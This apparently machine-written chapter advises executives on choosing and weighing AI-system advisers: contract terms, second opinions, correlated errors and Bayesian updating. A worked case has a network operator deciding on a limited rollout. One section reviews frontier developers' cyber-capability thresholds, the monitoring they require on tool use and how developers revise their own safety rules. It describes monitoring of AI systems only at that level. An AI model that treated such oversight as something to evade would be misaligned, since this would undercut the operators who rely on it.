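This leaves out what the independent firm doesn't know. It may notice only 60% of unsuitable systems, compared with 90% for a firm that has installed several. If the independent firm reports every unsuitable system it notices, it is still the better adviser unless the installer reports more than two thirds of those it notices. The chief executive can't observe that share, but can get some idea of it from how much money the installer has at stake.

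The operator can get some of an installer's knowledge without asking it for a recommendation. It could pay an experienced installer to spend two days answering the independent firm's questions about what went wrong elsewhere. The installer may hold something back, but the independent firm can check the answers with the installer's former clients.

### Terms for hiring an adviser

The operator's contract for advice should contain five terms.

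| Term | Failure it prevents | How evasion shows |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in money of all income from affected vendors | The leader hires an adviser without knowing what it gains from a purchase | The vendor's list of payments differs from the adviser's |
| No follow-on work for two years | The adviser recommends a system in order to install it | The adviser or a sister company appears among the installer's subcontractors |
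| Fixed fee, no success fee | The adviser pushes for a quick signature | Part of the fee falls due only in a phase that follows a purchase |
| Right to reach the board | Managers soften or bury an unwelcome report | Conclusions change between drafts without new evidence |
| Cooling-off period of one year | The adviser's staff write with a job at the vendor in mind | The vendor hires them as contractors instead |

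The statement of income should cover the past three years and the next three, and include income from the vendor's competitors, training subsidies, referral fees and investments. The client learns nothing from a sentence such as "we may have relationships with companies mentioned in this report", because it is true of nearly every large firm. If the consultancy reports that the vendor paid it 6 million dollars last year for work at other companies, banning it from follow-on work at the operator won't remove the conflict, and the operator should look for another adviser.

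Cain warns that people may go to some expense to avoid the exact conditions that trigger a duty to disclose. If the contract requires the adviser to disclose only "fees", a vendor can pay for a joint marketing campaign, which the adviser doesn't have to report. The head of internal audit should therefore ask the vendor for its own list of everything it has given the adviser and compare it with the adviser's disclosure.

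The ban on follow-on work has to cover subcontracts and sister companies. Otherwise, the adviser can recommend the system, let another firm win the installation contract, and do most of the work as its subcontractor. A two-year ban is long enough to cover the rollout and the first round of extensions. The operator should check the installer's list of subcontractors before signing the contract and the installer's invoices afterwards.

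The fee should be the same whether the adviser recommends buying, waiting or hiring more planners, and it should be due when the adviser delivers the report. The money should come from the board's budget, so that the adviser has less reason to please the technology chief.

The adviser should have the right to send its full report to the board without anyone's permission, and the technology chief should need the board's consent to end the contract early. Managers may still correct factual errors, but only in writing, and the adviser should keep every draft. The right to publish also matters for an evaluator of a frontier model, because people outside the company bear much of the risk. Standards such as AEF-1 can save each evaluator from having to negotiate these terms alone.

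Since the operator can't easily stop the adviser's staff from changing jobs, it can hold back 60,000 dollars of the adviser's fee for a year and keep the money if anyone who worked on the report joins the vendor in that time, as an employee or a contractor. This gives the adviser a reason to choose staff who aren't looking for a job with the vendor. The operator's technology chief should accept a similar condition, since a job offer from the vendor could influence the choice as much as the bonus does.

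The operator may find no qualified firm that will accept all five terms. It could then shorten the cooling-off period, because few of the adviser's staff will receive an offer from the vendor. It should give up the ban on follow-on work last, because this adviser would earn most of its money from installation. If it has to give up that ban too, it should ask the firm only for evidence and have someone else make the recommendation.

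## Second opinions, disagreement and the final decision

A consultancy has recommended an AI system to a network operator and hopes to install it. The operator's chief executive wants a second opinion from a firm that does no installation work. If the two firms disagree, the chief executive will have to decide which one to believe without being able to follow all of the technical arguments.

### Choosing between experts

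In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what others think of their competence, their interests, and their track records. He thinks Hardwig, who argued that laypeople have to defer to experts, paid too little attention to this evidence.

A layperson can't check most of an expert's premises but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He warns against relying on speed and polish, which practised debaters have whether or not they are right. AI assistants have since made polish even less informative, because either firm can now produce a fluent answer to any objection within a minute. The chief executive should look for answers that cite a test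 result.

Opinions about an expert's competence include formal credentials, but few of these exist for judging AI agents.

Interests are easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs that already looked promising, so bias may not explain the whole difference. If two experts differ only in that one has an interest, Goldman thinks it reasonable to trust the other more.

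In AI, both experts often have an interest, since most people who know frontier models well have ties to an AI laboratory. Goldman also worries about biases that a whole field shares, for example when researchers exaggerate their evidence to win funding. A leader who can't find a disinterested expert can look for two whose interests conflict. If the vendor's engineer and a competitor's engineer both say that agent systems plan badly in storms, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two engineers from the same company.

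Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can't calculate the date of an eclipse but can see on the day whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right presumably has some expertise, especially if there were many possible wrong answers.

Advisers on AI have short track records, and success with last year's models may not carry over to this year's. The chief executive can start a new record by asking both firms to predict, before the tests, how many plans the planners will have to correct and how long repairs will take. A handful of predictions won't reliably show which adviser is better, though. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the worse adviser will still match or beat the better one over ten predictions about 22% of the time.

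A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues for giving up the search for a general solution. That may be right for someone who is only curious and can suspend judgement. An executive can't suspend judgement, because refusing to choose between the firms is a decision to leave the company without the system.

### Why five advisers can be worth less than two

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose n advisers each estimate how much faster the system will make repairs. Their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. The error variance (the average squared error, if nobody is biased) of their average estimate, as a share of one adviser's, is

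(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Averaging the estimates of five advisers whose errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6 leaves 0.68 of a single adviser's error variance. Averaging two advisers with independent errors leaves 0.5, so the two are better than the five. Even a hundred advisers with a correlation of 0.6 would still leave more than 0.6.

The network operator's technology chief, consultancy and vendor probably make highly correlated errors, since all three rely on the vendor's figures and may have asked the same AI model about them. Averaging their estimates would not remove a bias they share. If all three overestimate the benefit by 10 percentage points because they want the sale, their average will also be 10 points too high.

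Goldman similarly argues that counting a guru's followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, because they believe whatever the guru believes. The same is true of a second adviser who doesn't always agree with the first but is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. For example, if a consultant reads another firm's report and endorses it 90% of the time, whether the system is safe or not, the endorsement adds no evidence that the system is safe.

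The operator should give the second firm the test records but withhold the consultancy's report until the firm has written down its own conclusion, so that it has a chance to notice what the consultancy missed.

### How much a yes or a no should count

The earlier comparison of a strict and an agreeable consultancy covered only endorsements, but a refusal can be informative too. Suppose the chief executive initially thinks there is a 70% chance that the system is safe. The consultancy says yes to 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. After it says yes, the probability that the system is safe is

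(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 79%.

| Adviser | Says yes to safe systems | Says yes to unsafe systems | Chance of safety after a yes | Chance of safety after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy that hopes to install | 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Independent firm | 85% | 15% | 93% | 29% |

The independent firm's yes is far more informative than the first consultancy's. Even if three such consultancies judged independently of one another and all said yes, the probability would rise only to 90%.

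But a rejection from the consultancy lowers the probability that the system is safe more than a rejection from the independent firm does. The consultancy is eight times as likely to reject an unsafe system as a safe one, because it loses so much money by rejecting any system that it does so only when the evidence is hard to ignore. The independent firm is five to six times as likely. Advice that goes against the adviser's own interest is therefore usually the most informative advice a leader can get.

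The leader has to check that the advice really goes against the adviser's interest. A consultancy might reject one vendor's system because it earns more from installing another's, or criticise a trivial feature so that its praise for the rest sounds impartial.

Nobody knows these rates exactly. If the consultancy says yes to 80% of unsafe systems, its yes raises the probability that the system is safe only from 70% to 73%. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much the value of the firm's yes depends on whether it ever says no.

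### What a second opinion does to the first

Hiring a second adviser can make the first one's advice worse. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, tested this online with university alumni. An adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 301 were filled. Another participant saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10. The adviser earned $5 if this estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. Some of the estimators also heard from a second adviser, who gained only from accuracy but didn't know the exact number.

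Among the first advisers who knew about the second adviser, 79% overstated the number of dots by at least 10, compared with 51% of the other first advisers. Those who knew exaggerated by 173 dots on average, and the others by 105. Those who knew were also more willing to admit wanting to maximise their own payoff. In another experiment, advisers exaggerated more when the participant could buy a second opinion for $2, whether or not the participant bought one.

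Participants still did better with two advisers. In the first experiment, 48% of those with two advisers got within 10 dots, compared with 29% of those with only the conflicted adviser. Participants with two advisers gave the second adviser's number about twice as much weight as the first's, although they would have done better to ignore the first.

First advisers exaggerated by 70 dots on average when the second adviser also knew the exact number and cost only 50 cents. They exaggerated by 138 dots when the second adviser was expensive, badly informed or both. Sah and Loewenstein also found that advisers exaggerated less when they risked losing future business.

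These advisers knew the right answer, so any exaggeration was deliberate. A consultant who believes in the system may react differently. But the remedy takes little effort. The chief executive should tell the consultancy at the start that a competent firm will check its work using the same records, rather than merely mention that the company "may seek other views".

Executives may also be reluctant to seek a second opinion. Schwartz, Luce and Ariely (2011), in *Are consumers too trusting?*, found that people recognise when a second opinion would help but are less willing to seek one about their own adviser, partly to keep the relationship harmonious. According to Sah and Loewenstein, the same research found that dental patients were more likely to get needlessly expensive treatment from a dentist they had seen for longer. An executive who has worked with a technology chief for ten years might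 feel the same reluctance. If the company requires a second opinion on every critical AI system, advisers don't have to take the request personally.

Leaders can also give too much weight to their own first estimate. Psychologists who study advice, among them Ilan Yaniv, have found that people tend to do this, probably because they know their own reasons better than the adviser's. It does little harm when the leader and adviser are equally good judges. If their errors are independent and the leader gives their own estimate 70% of the weight, the error variance is 58% of what it would be without advice, compared with 50% for equal weights. But if the adviser's error variance is only a quarter of the leader's, the same 70% weighting leaves 51% of the variance, while the best weighting would leave 20%.

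Sticking to one's own estimate offers some protection against a biased adviser. But people may also defer too readily to AI systems, as when Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers. A chief executive who has written down an estimate should therefore also write down what evidence would change it.

### Criteria that come before the advice

The operator's chief executive signed a page of criteria before the tests, so that no recommendation could influence the standard. Frontier developers have also tried to set criteria for dangerous capabilities before testing.

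OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for the capabilities the company considers most dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The document announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had met this threshold.

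A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that a few days of test results and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and kept many of the model's training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

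The threshold was well over a year old by then, so nobody could have chosen it to suit Astra's results. It also rightly required OpenAI to act even without proof that the model was dangerous.

But OpenAI can still release a model that crosses the threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rates Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, and someone has to judge whether they are strong enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, says it is very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough. An adviser who wants a release can therefore concede that the model is dangerous but argue that its safeguards are adequate.

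OpenAI has since added more points where someone must make that judgement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The company's advisory group "may" review these decisions, but a leader who copies the procedure should make the group's review mandatory. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to require this.

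### Rules that their author can rewrite

A company that writes its own criteria can also change them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason, also addressed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is that such a release would make the world more dangerous anyway and limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer.

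These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. It would probably have to decide soon after a competitor's launch, when it would have the most to lose by waiting. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same revision, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but a promise to pause is most valuable when the developer would lose a lot by pausing.

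OpenAI has been rewriting its framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported this in August, just as Astra was approaching the highest threshold. The timing looks suspicious, but the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a good reason to want to go beyond its existing framework, and the rewrite could make the rules stricter rather than looser.

Both companies also slowed down in 2026 without a binding promise to do so. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It says the suspension put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports both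 decisions.

OpenAI's leaders now propose shared standards for all developers, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the company's published figures. Mowshowitz still calls the decision to publish them an excellent sign. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits, and until someone does enforce them, each developer can keep changing its own limits.

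The network operator can solve this problem more easily, because its chief executive answers to a board. The board should keep the signed page of criteria and vote on any changes, which should apply only to the next system. Otherwise, someone will argue during the trial that a 2% error limit was always too strict.

### The network operator decides

The chief executive spent six of the ten hours on the system's purpose, the acceptable harm, who would suffer it and how to reverse the decision. Before opening the recommendations, the chief executive also works out how sure the company needs to be. If G is the gain from a safe system and L is the expected loss from an unsafe one, buying is worthwhile when the probability of safety is above

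L / (L + G).

Under a full rollout, an unsafe system would cost the company $23 million even if it left after a year, with $14 million going to the vendor and $9 million to installation. If there is also a 10% chance of a failure that costs $200 million, the expected loss L is $43 million. If a safe system would gain the company $5 million, it needs to be about 90% sure that the system is safe to justify a full rollout.

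Installation for a limited start in two districts costs only 2 million dollars. Because few lines are involved and a person confirms that each one is dead, the chance of a large failure might be 1%, which makes L 18 million dollars. If the delay reduces the gain to 4 million, the company needs to be 82% sure. The limits therefore reduce both the possible loss and the confidence the decision requires.

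The company has paid 400,000 dollars for the consultancy's analysis, 200,000 for the test on 3,000 recorded cases, 18,000 for a second firm's recheck of 600 of those plans, and 600,000 for a recommendation from the independent firm, on terms that bar that firm from later work on the system. The four pieces of advice cost about 1.2 million dollars in total, less than 3% of the price of the whole project.

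None of the 3,000 plans would have sent a crew to work on a live line. The planners corrected 51 of them (1.7%), within the 2% limit. Repairs were 13% faster than with the ordinary scheduling program, well short of the vendor's 30% but above the required 10%. The consultancy concludes that the system has passed and recommends a full rollout.

The independent firm advises against this. Nine of the 51 corrections were to the 150 storm plans, an error rate of 6%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, but even the low end is above the limit. The firm supports a limited start, with planners handling every storm themselves.

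The chief executive sends each firm the other's report and asks for a one-page reply. The consultancy answers that storms make up only 5% of the cases and that the average is within the limit. It doesn't explain the nine corrections. The independent firm points out that customers most need the system to work during storms. The technology chief then agrees that planners should keep control during storms, although this delays the rollout and the bonus. The chief executive gives this agreement a lot of weight because it costs the technology chief money.

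With the earlier rates and the same 70% starting probability, a yes from the consultancy and a no from the independent firm leave a 39% chance that a full rollout would be safe, far below the required 90%. Both firms consider a limited start safe, which raises the probability that it is safe to 95%. This figure is somewhat too high because both firms relied on the same tests, but the independent firm's yes would be enough by itself.

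It takes three hours to read the reports, trace the main claims to their documents and compare the two replies. In the last hour, the chief executive decides to recommend a limited start, and the board approves it. The system may draft maintenance schedules outside the excluded districts and plan switching in two districts for six months, except in storms. The company can still leave the contract after a year. Because the consultancy did not make the deciding recommendation, it may bid for the installation.

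The chief executive also writes a two-page record. It lists the alternatives, including the scheduling program and more planners, and what each adviser recommended and stood to gain. It also includes the consultancy's case for a full rollout in its own words, the storm results, and the 95% estimate. The company can use the record to check whether it ignored a warning or had bad luck if the trial fails, and the record will still be evidence that the storm results worried people if the trial succeeds.

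The record ends with the events that would reverse the decision.

| Trigger | Who watches for it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A plan would have left a line live for a crew | Planners and field crews | The system stops planning at once |
| Planners correct 10 or more plans in a batch of 200 | Head of internal audit | The trial stops |
| Nobody can show within 30 minutes that a suspicious action was harmless | Engineer on duty | Planners take over until someone explains it |
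| The vendor changes the underlying model | Head of internal audit, who checks the version every month | The system drafts plans offline until it passes the tests again |
| After ten months, repairs are less than 10% faster than with the scheduling program | Head of internal audit | The company leaves the contract at the end of the first year |

The chief executive took the 30-minute rule from OpenAI, whose staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within that time that a top-priority alert was false. The last check comes after ten months because the company needs time to give notice before the first year ends.

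The engineer on duty can stop the system without asking anyone and loses no pay over a false alarm. Only the board can restart the system after it has produced a dangerous plan, and the technology chief, whose bonus is still pending, takes no part in that decision.
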